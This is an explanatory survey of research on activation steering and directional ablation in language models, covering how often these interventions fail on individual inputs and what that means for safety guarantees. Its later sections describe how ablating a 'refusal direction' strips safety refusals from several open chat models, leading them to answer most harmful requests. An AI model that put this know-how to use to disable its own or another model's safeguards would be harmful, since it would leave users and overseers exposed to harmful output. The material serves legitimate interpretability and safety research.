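# What the exceptions to steering and ablation imply for AI safety guarantees

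## What are steering and ablation, and what is an exception to them?

Steering and ablation change what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers use them to find out which part of a model's computation produces a behaviour, such as refusing a request or asking a clarifying question, and some hope to use them as safeguards. These interventions usually have their intended effect on most inputs but not all. An input on which an intervention fails is an exception to it, and all its exceptions together form its residue. How much a small residue matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the successes.

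### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and from the last list computes a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose internals anyone can inspect, has 80 layers, and each activation holds 8,192 numbers.

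Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it receives, so the activation at any depth equals the token's starting numbers plus every update so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this running sum as a shared channel through which the parts of a model exchange information. Components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, which is why "bank" starts with the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank" but ends up with different ones. The running sum also makes intervention easy, because if a researcher adds something at layer 40, all the later layers work on the altered total.

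### Directions and the difference of means

Just as two numbers specify an arrow on a sheet of paper, 8,192 numbers specify an arrow in a space with 8,192 axes. A direction r is an arrow of length one. The dot product h·r measures how far an activation h extends along r. To compute it, we multiply each number in h by the matching number in r and add the results.

Directions are interesting because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction r, that h·r measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding r to h strengthens it. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that works may not be the only representation of its concept in the model, or a complete one.

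The usual way to find a direction needs two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher records the activation at the same layer and token position for every prompt, averages each set, and subtracts:

δ = (mean activation, behaviour present) − (mean activation, behaviour absent), and r = δ / |δ|

Subtracting one set's average from the other's leaves only the average differences between them, including differences the researcher never intended. Each layer and position yields its own candidate, and the researcher picks one, often by testing which works best, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains.

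A mathematical argument supports this recipe. Suppose the model's own version of the concept differs somewhat from the researcher's labels, but some linear formula β·h + c measures it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that if the formula predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then β·δ > 0. Adding δ therefore raises the value of every such formula, while adding a vector in any other direction lowers the value of at least one of them.

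Adding αr changes the linear formula's value by α(β·r), the same amount for every input. If a behaviour followed such a formula, steering could not increase it on some inputs and decrease it on others. When steering does this and the scoring is sound, the linear formula stops holding somewhere between the edited layer and the answer.

### The two formulas

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

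h' = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. Every activation shifts by the same amount, whatever its original value.

Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The amount that ablation subtracts depends on the input. Because r has length one, h'·r = h·r − h·r = 0, so ablation removes the component along r and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Researchers commonly apply the formula at every layer and token position, which, according to *From Directions to Cones* (2025), stops the model from representing the direction at all. If they ablated at only one layer, later layers could add the component back.

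Other experiments remove a whole component, such as one attention head, and must replace its output with another value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because it is not inherently neutral for the model. Resample ablation instead inserts the same component's activation from a different input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes only the information that varies between inputs and keeps the model close to its usual range of activations.

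### Sufficient and necessary

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied both formulas to one behavior of Llama-3.3-70B. When a request has a mildly unkind or ill-judged premise, the model sometimes answers and sometimes asks a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means at layer 40 from 50 such prompts and tested it on 50 others. Without intervention, the model asked a question on 40% of the test prompts. Steering with α = 12, which adds a vector about as long as a typical activation at that layer, raised the share to 86%, and α = −12 lowered it to zero. Ablation cut the number of questions from 21 in 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 with the two sets of prompts swapped. Ablating a random direction made almost no difference.

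If adding r produces a behaviour that was absent, that suggests r is sufficient for the behaviour, given everything else the model was computing. If removing r stops a behaviour that was present, that suggests r is necessary for it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) also treats steering as a test of sufficiency and ablation as a test of necessity, and adds that successful steering alone does not establish that a single direction controls a behaviour.

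Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither property implies the other. For example, if either of two sensors can set off an alarm, triggering one is sufficient to set it off, but disconnecting that sensor does not prevent the alarm, because the other still works. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that methods which look for a circuit (the subset of a model's components that carries out a task) by removing parts cannot fully recover such either-or arrangements.

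A direction is strictly necessary for a behaviour only if the behaviour never occurs without it. In Jalal-Kamali's first test, ablation turned 14 of the original 21 questions into answers and left the other 7 as questions. It also turned 2 answers into questions. The direction was therefore not necessary for the behaviour on those 7 prompts. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most but not all of the behaviour. It is not yet known what accounts for the rest.

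### Five kinds of exception

1. No effect: the behaviour continues after ablation, as on those 7 prompts, or fails to appear under steering.
2. A partial effect: the behaviour changes in the intended direction but not far enough. Whether this counts as a failure depends on where the scorer draws the line.
3. A reversed effect: the behaviour moves the opposite way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerability" for this, and it can be common even where the average effect is positive. Jalal-Kamali's 2 reversals are too few to mean much, since ablating a random direction also turned one answer into a question.
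4. Incoherent output: the text degenerates. Wang and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the response is also coherent. Without that condition, gibberish would pass as a successful ablation, because gibberish rarely contains the unwanted behaviour.
5. Recovery during the answer: the intervention takes hold and then loses its grip while still switched on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability.

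Which inputs are exceptions also depends on the settings. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment the share of questions rose from 40% to 50%, 60% and 86% as α went from 0 to 3, 6 and 12, so some prompts that resisted a weak push gave way to a strong one. But strength has a price. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested a range of personality traits and writing styles and found that coherence fell steadily as steering grew stronger, while most traits showed most clearly at moderate strength. Past some point, a larger α trades inputs with no effect for inputs with garbled answers. (Jalal-Kamali's outputs stayed fluent even at 12.)

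### A toy example

Imagine a model whose activations have only two coordinates, x and y, and a behaviour that occurs whenever x + y is more than 2. Input A has the activation (3, 0.5) and input B has (1, 2.5). Each activation's coordinates add up to 3.5, so both inputs trigger the behaviour.

A researcher who has discovered only x ablates r = (1, 0). A becomes (0, 0.5), with a total of 0.5, and the behaviour stops. B becomes (0, 2.5), with a total of 2.5, and the behaviour continues. If the test set holds 99 inputs like A and one like B, the success rate is 99%, even though the researcher's account omits half the mechanism.

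Steering would not have revealed the gap, because adding 3 to x triggers the behaviour on every input whose coordinates are zero or more. The researcher would see a perfect score and could reasonably call x sufficient. The only hint comes from ablating x on a single input, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

The choice of measure can hide even that hint. Barez and colleagues propose reporting "behavioural coverage", the fraction of inputs on which intervening on a component has at least some minimum effect. Removing x lowers the total x + y by 3 points for A and 1 point for B. If the minimum is set at 1 point, coverage is 100%, even though B still triggers the behaviour.

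### Three claims that a success rate has to support

A success rate is direct evidence for the modest claim that the intervention usually works, as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the test. The 99% in the toy example depends on the mix of inputs as much as on the model. With equal numbers of A and B, the success rate would be 50% with the same model.

A success rate is much weaker evidence for the bolder claim that researchers understand the mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces the behaviour. The toy example is not unusual in this respect. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisited an earlier finding that truthfulness in a small language model seemed to reside in 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They searched for the best possible edit at those heads, and it made the model about as truthful as retraining the whole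 model did. But when they did the same at 16 randomly chosen heads, the edits were often just as good. An edit can therefore succeed almost completely without revealing where the model encodes the behaviour. An edit can also fail when the mechanism is fully understood. Anyone who knows the toy example's rule, x + y > 2, can predict that removing x will fail on B.

The most important claim for safety is that the intervention excludes the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour will not occur on any input in a stated set. A single exception in the set refutes this claim, however high the success rate. A perfect test score proves it only if the test included every input in the set. If somebody can choose the inputs, it does not help that an exception is rare, because that person can send the input that causes it every time.

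### How strong a guarantee can be

The weakest statement is an observed rate, for example that the intervention worked on 99 of 100 test inputs. Strictly, this describes only those 100 inputs and does not yet predict the result on any other.

A probability bound is a stronger claim, that the chance of failure on inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution D is at most some number ε. To establish it, the tester has to draw the test inputs from D, and the bound no longer applies if the inputs in use come from a different distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda say that results from activation patching, the family of methods that includes resample ablation, are similarly limited to the prompt distributions used in the experiment.

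The strongest is a worst-case claim, which covers every input in a defined set, common or rare. In the toy example, removing x stops the behaviour for every input with y no greater than 2, because only y is left and it does not exceed 2. The proof takes one line and needs no test data. It does not cover B, where y is 2.5, so its practical value depends on whether anyone can tell that the inputs in use stay inside the set. EleutherAI's theorem on the difference of means is also a worst-case claim, but it covers a set of linear formulas rather than prompts, and it guarantees nothing about the model's answer to any particular prompt.

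## How often does steering fail, and on which inputs?

Early work on steering mostly reported averages over a test set. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure the effect on each input separately. They found that steering often shifted the model's behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. In later multiple-choice tests, this happened on roughly a third of inputs, and the rate varied widely between behaviours. Researchers now use patterns in these failures to predict where steering will fail.

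### Measuring one input at a time

Tan and colleagues tested steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of which contain model-written questions about a chatbot's personality, opinions and attitude to risk. Each question offers two answers, one of which shows the behaviour being tested. In the dataset on short-sightedness, for example, the two answers might be to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

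Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Tan and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers:

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They then added λδ to the activations for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, where δ is the full-length difference of means. An input's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted through the seven margins. A slope of 2 means that adding δ once raises the margin by about 2. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

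Slopes varied widely in every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. They clustered around one positive value in datasets where steering worked well, but often formed two clusters where it worked badly, sometimes on opposite sides of zero. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning their slopes were negative. A vector with no consistent effect would also produce negative slopes on about half the inputs, because its effects would scatter evenly around zero. But two clusters on opposite sides of zero suggest that the vector works for one group of inputs and against another.

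Steering does not necessarily change the model's answer on an anti-steerable input. If the margin drops from 5 to 4, the model still picks the same option. These rates include every input that steering pushes in the wrong direction, so the share that ends up with the wrong answer is smaller.

### How an average hides reversals

Suppose steering changes the margins of ten inputs by these amounts:

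+4, +4, +3, +3, +2, +1, +1, −1, −2, −3

The average change in margin is +1.2, so someone reporting only the average would call the intervention a success, although three of the ten inputs moved the wrong way. Adding exactly 1.2 to every margin would give the same average with no reversals. The average can be positive even when most inputs move the wrong way. For example, if four inputs gain 4 and six lose 1, the average is +1.

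Fitting a line does not avoid the problem. The slope of the averaged margins equals the average of the individual slopes, so a single score for a dataset does not show how much the individual slopes vary.

### The letter on the answer

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the answer that showed the behaviour was A or B, and "Yes" or "No", so that the vector would not simply encode a letter or a word. The model was still easier to steer when the desired answer was B in a dataset about accepting neutral changes to its goals, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Format explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

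Here the slope itself depended on the letter, and balancing the training data had not prevented this. Models' familiar tendency to favour one option doesn't explain it, because a fixed preference for A changes the margin by the same amount with and without steering and so cancels out of the slope.

Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). The two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the behaviours or the questions rather than from one model's quirks.

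Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under new instructions, such as a system message telling the model to show the behaviour or avoid it. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, though usually less well. The more the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the worse the vectors transferred. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

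### Seven ways to build a vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would produce a more reliable vector, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. A training prompt could include a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They tested the seven combinations that include at least one of these, since leaving out all three would produce two identical prompts and no difference to average. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it at λ = 1 on 500 others, always in the same plain format.

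All seven prompt types raised the margin on average, and none clearly beat the rest. But they also lowered it on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

Cosine similarity between the seven vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Braun (2025) extended this work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and found that the same datasets tended to be easy to steer whichever prompt type was used, with many correlations between prompt types above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual inputs, and some were negative. The behaviour thus largely determines how many exceptions there are, while the training prompts help determine which inputs they are, so a list of exceptions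 depends on the particular vector as well as the model.

### Warning signs in the training data

Braun and colleagues found that measurements taken before any steering can predict which behaviours will steer badly. One such measurement is how closely the training examples agree in direction. Each question gives its own activation difference, and δ is the average of these differences. If two questions give (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), and both point almost exactly along it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each lies more than 70 degrees away from it, so the disagreement can't be seen from the average alone. Across the 36 datasets, closer agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

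Another measurement is how well δ separates the two groups of training activations. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group means and computed

d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means on that line and σ₊ and σ₋ their spreads. In datasets that steered well the groups barely touched. In datasets that steered badly they overlapped.

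Braun concludes in the thesis that the method is too simple, because the model may represent the behaviour in a way that no fixed vector can match. More data would probably not help, since for most datasets a vector built from 100 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500. Even in the six datasets where steering worked best, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs were anti-steerable.

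Other results in the thesis make this diagnosis less certain. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree much more closely, but did not make steering more reliable. Low agreement is still a useful warning of unreliable steering when comparing behaviours.

Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations, and they separated the two groups with little or no overlap even in datasets that steered badly. This is little evidence that a good direction exists that the average misses, because the test used 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups, however the points are labeled.

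*Curveball Steering* (2026) supports Braun's diagnosis more directly. It sorted activations without the target behaviour into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially in direction from the vector for the whole dataset, so a single vector is a compromise that may work poorly in some regions of activation space.

### When the information is there but steering does nothing

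Some concepts barely respond to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to predict how well steering will work without any training. Billa applied the model's last step, which produces the logits, to activations from earlier layers and scored each layer by how often the correct answer got the highest logit. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best score at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The concept of which continent a place belongs to scored high, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

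The test also shows why steering can fail even when a concept is present in the activations. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered the right answer on more than 70% of prompts in each of five tasks. The model's own last step recovered none of the answers, and steering at that layer had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where the last step could use the information.

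Billa's evidence covers only single-token answers, and the strong correlations depended on closely matched concepts. Across the five more varied tasks, the correlation was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. The method predicts which concepts and layers will respond to steering, but not on which prompts steering will fail.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, predicted the outcome of steering on individual prompts. They steered three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B-it and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They used two ways of building vectors, with a total of 63 strength settings across the two, and collected about 1.4 million answers. Another language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer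 addressed the prompt coherently). Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

Steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of answers, depending on the model and method. These figures include answers at many strengths that were far too low or too high, so they understate how often steering works at a well-chosen strength. The right strength varied widely, mostly between concepts but also between prompts. Surprisingly, simple surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Behaviours such as asking a clarifying question succeeded 13% to 30% of the time.

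Fan and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of an answer, which they generated with steering on. They then ran the same tokens through the model without steering and compared the activations at several layers. Because the text was identical, any difference between the two runs came from the intervention. A classifier trained on these comparisons sorted answers into the three groups with an F1 score of about 0.8 for vectors built from differences of means. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, here averaged over the groups.) The score was about 0.7 on concepts absent from the training data.

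More than 75% of the predictive information came from the first two tokens, and the direction the activations moved mattered more than the distance. The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of the answers with too much steering, but only 68% to 77% of those with too little. It often misclassified successes as cases of too little steering, possibly because the two can differ by a single phrase.

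These results are the best evidence so far that failures on individual prompts are predictable. But they provide little evidence about reversals, because answers that move away from the concept are grouped with answers that do not move at all. A prediction made early in an answer could also miss a later recovery.

### How far a push stays linear

Researchers have also asked why the same push has such different effects. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines how far a model can be pushed before the effect stops being proportional to the push. For one input, the change in some score f after adding λ times a vector is approximately

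f(λ) − f(0) ≈ aλ + ½bλ² + ⅙cλ³

Here a is the initial slope, b the curvature and c the rate at which the curvature changes. The linear account of steering includes only the aλ term. The post defines a radius within which the absolute values of the other two terms sum to at most half the size of the first.

Suppose a = 2, b = −8 and c = 0 for a score that steering is meant to raise. The radius is 0.25, and a push of that size raises the score by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A push of 1 changes it by 2 − 4 = −2, so on this input the same vector raises the score at low strength and lowers it at high strength.

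Tests of the formula on next-token loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, covered eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, with 120 inputs for each. The correlation between the predicted and measured radius ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models. At a multiplier of 1, a common choice in steering research, the effect was no longer proportional to the multiplier on 92% of inputs for the median combination of model, layer and method.

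An intervention can fail this test and still steer the model. In a benchmark where a model has to forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities, the standard strength worked, even though it was between 3 and 54 times the strength calculated from the radius. The calculated strengths removed less of the knowledge and also damaged the model's other abilities too much. When an intervention works outside the radius, the linear account no longer explains why.

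### Removing the sharp part of a vector

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used curvature to repair steering. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four behaviours: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests. They tried three layers for each pairing of model and behaviour, giving 36 conditions. The loss L was low when the model gave high probability to a first word typical of the behaviour, such as, for refusal, the "I" in "I can't help with that".

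The second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector form a matrix H, and the curvature along any direction u is uᵀHu. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the largest curvature sharp. Small changes along them have large effects, and they argue that these effects vary erratically between inputs because they depend on how the later layers amplify each one. They estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and subtracted the part of the steering vector that lay along them:

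v_cleaned = v − Pv

where Pv is the sharp part. It made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Even at 5%, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is √0.95, or about 0.97, so they look almost the same.

In longer answers, though, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions that Azizi and colleagues tested, which covered three of the four behaviours. The most striking case was a vector meant to strengthen refusals. The original lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned version raised it to between 88% and 98%. The cleaned vector also did better than a sign-flipped version of the original in all four refusal conditions where the researchers compared the two.

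The evidence that sharp directions actively reverse behaviour is weaker. Steering along the sharp part alone gave "anti-steer" rates of 53% to 100%. But Azizi and colleagues count an input as anti-steered if an unwanted first word ends up more likely than the wanted one, and this may already have been true of some inputs before steering. Random vectors also scored 60% to 86% in most conditions. The improvement in full answers is more convincing because it comes from comparing two vectors on the same task. On honest disagreement, though, the cleaned vector left the models more honest than the original vector did, but not reliably more honest than they were without steering.

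### Predicting an exception and explaining it

Many of the exceptions are systematic rather than random noise, and some can be predicted in advance. The answer's letter helps predict them, two different models struggle with the same datasets, and the first tokens of an answer give some indication of the outcome.

However, researchers can predict exceptions without explaining them. Someone who knows that B answers steer better in a dataset can predict many of its exceptions without knowing what the letter does inside the model. An explanation should also identify what change would turn an exception into a success, and why it would work. Azizi and colleagues come closest to such an explanation, because they changed the vector and the results improved. But they averaged the curvature over a dozen prompts, so their analysis describes what is wrong with a vector but not why it fails on one prompt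 and works on another.

Predicting when steering will fail is useful even without knowing why it fails, because an operator could steer only when a classifier predicts success and use another safeguard otherwise. The classifier would also make errors. The one built by Fan and colleagues mislabelled 23% to 32% of the answers with too little steering. None of these studies searched for prompts designed to defeat steering, so their failure rates apply only to inputs that weren't chosen to make it fail.

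## Does removing one direction remove all of a model's refusals?

In some chat models, ablating one direction removes every refusal in a test set of harmful requests. In others, about half or nearly all of those refusals remain. Refusals for reasons other than harm also often remain. Researchers have studied refusal more closely than most behaviours, but they disagree about what the remaining refusals mean.

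### The original claim

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this behaviour in 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions as the differences between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. Ablating this direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, a steered Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". They concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

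A second test, which counted how often the ablated models gave harmful answers to 159 harmful requests, had less uniform results. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of the requests. Three Llama-2 models did so for only 4% to 23% when they had their usual system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Removing the system prompt raised the Llama-2 figures to 61% to 80% but hardly changed the Qwen figures. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording alone did not explain the gap. With that prompt in place, something other than the ablated direction still kept the Llama-2 models from giving harmful answers to most requests.

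Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their method cannot distinguish these, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in content and in the response they get. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. A model could still represent a request as harmful after it stopped refusing.

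### Many directions that each work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every vector of the form

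λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cone had little effect, especially in small models.

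These cones are compatible with the finding that ablating one direction can be enough. In the earlier toy model, a behaviour occurs whenever x + y is more than 2. For the activation (1.5, 1.5), ablating either x or y lowers the total to 1.5, so two researchers could each find a different direction and correctly report that removing it stops the behaviour. For (2.5, 2.5), either ablation leaves a total of 2.5, so the behaviour still occurs and both researchers would record an exception.

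Yet ablating a single direction, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, does work for every input in this model, because it always makes x + y exactly zero. The exceptions arose because each researcher had found only part of that direction. Now suppose instead that the behaviour occurs whenever x or y is more than 2. Ablating x stops it for (10, 0) but not for (0, 10). Ablating the diagonal turns these activations into (5, −5) and (−5, 5), which both still trigger it. No single direction works for every input here, because the behaviour has two separate causes. Someone who has ablated only x sees exceptions under both rules and cannot tell which rule applies.

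### When are two directions independent?

Ablating one direction can change an activation's component along another in later layers, even if the two directions are at right angles. The other component is unchanged only at the layer where the ablation takes place. Suppose that the next layer adds x to y, turning (3, 1) into (3, 4). If a researcher ablates x first, the activation enters that layer as (0, 1) and leaves unchanged, so y ends up at 1 instead of 4.

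Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer considered.

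They found several directions that passed, or came close to passing, and still controlled refusal. Each new direction tended to remove fewer refusals than the last, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together had a larger effect than ablating the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce a larger effect. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one cause within one model.

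This evidence is not conclusive, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which they had produced using the difference of means. They also enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt. An optimiser can also find a direction that changes a behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction. Wang and Veitch found something similar when edits to randomly chosen attention heads made a model more truthful. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to the prompt alone could weaken one of the new directions, so the model's ordinary computation can at least affect it.

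### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven of the sets related to safety or content policy, and four did not.

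The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the direction for general safety. Recomputing a direction from other prompts of the same kind gave an average similarity of at least 0.97, so noise does not explain the difference.

Yet steering along almost any of the 11 directions made the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues started from a test set in which the unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, steering raised the first rate to between 92% and 100% and the second to between 93% and 100%. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning a single control knob, but rates this high leave little room for differences between the directions to show. A clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the two rates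 nearly unchanged at 50% and 47%.

The choice of direction did affect how a model refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all 25 refusals they classified were about what an AI cannot do. The pattern was much weaker in Llama, where the most common explanation was safety, at 48%.

The kinds of refusal differed more under ablation. After a direction derived from safety prompts was removed, Gemma refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the seven safety-related sets, but 34% to 45% of those in the other four. It had refused all of these prompts before the ablation. Joad and colleagues reused the same prompts for Llama and Qwen without checking that those models had refused them too, which makes their results harder to interpret. Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety prompts but only 11% of the incomplete requests, so its results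 don't divide neatly between safety and everything else.

The refusals left in Gemma could come from a second mechanism or from an incomplete direction, like x in the toy model. Joad and colleagues found some support for the incomplete direction, because a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly than most directions computed from one kind. In the same comparison, a direction from safety prompts alone reversed fewer than 2% of Gemma's refusals. That is hard to reconcile with the other test, which removed nearly all safety refusals, and it suggests that the remaining refusals depend heavily on which prompts define the direction.

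Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core and that each adds something of its own. To look for the core, they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But they needed only 10 features to steer the model, and the overlap among the most important features could be smaller than the overlap among the full lists.

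### Counting the dimensions

Wang and colleagues made the disagreement measurable by defining a behaviour's steering dimensionality. Let S(k) be the success rate of an intervention that uses k directions at once. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if S(k) improves, or at least does not fall, up to k = t and then levels off. This must hold for both adding and ablating the directions, and t directions must be enough for reliable control.

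They applied this definition to two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with k set to 1, 2, 3 and 5. In the first, the model declines a harmful request because of its safety training. In the second, the model declines every request because it has been instructed to, even a request to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion.

Refusal from safety training had a dimensionality of one. Ablating one direction worked nearly as well as ablating five, and several different directions worked about equally well, as the cones would suggest. Ablation succeeded even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. This makes it less likely that safety instructions alone explain the refusals that remained in Llama-2, although the models differ.

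The same directions did little to stop instructed refusal. Wang and colleagues then built new directions specifically for it, but even five of these did not control it reliably. Ablation remained ineffective in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Wang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. One possible reason is that a model told to refuse is following an instruction, so removing its response to harm would not remove the cause of the refusal.

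Using more than five directions of the same sort would probably not help, because in Llama the success of one type of intervention levelled off at about three directions while ablation was still failing. The method may have missed the relevant directions. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from contrasting prompts and the instructed-refusal directions from contrasting answers, so the two results differ in method as well as in behaviour.

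### The same test in different models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared model families. In OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, ablation lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero on a set of borderline and harmful requests. On a separate set of harmful requests, the results were:

- OLMo-3-7B: from 57.5% to 0%
- Qwen2.5-7B: from 100% to 0%
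- Llama-3.1-8B: from 90% to 47.5%

Ablating the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 75% to 60%. Ablating random directions of matched size left accuracy at about 75%, so Llama's moral judgement evidently depends partly on the refusal direction. Ablating OLMo's refusal direction hardly changed its moral judgement.

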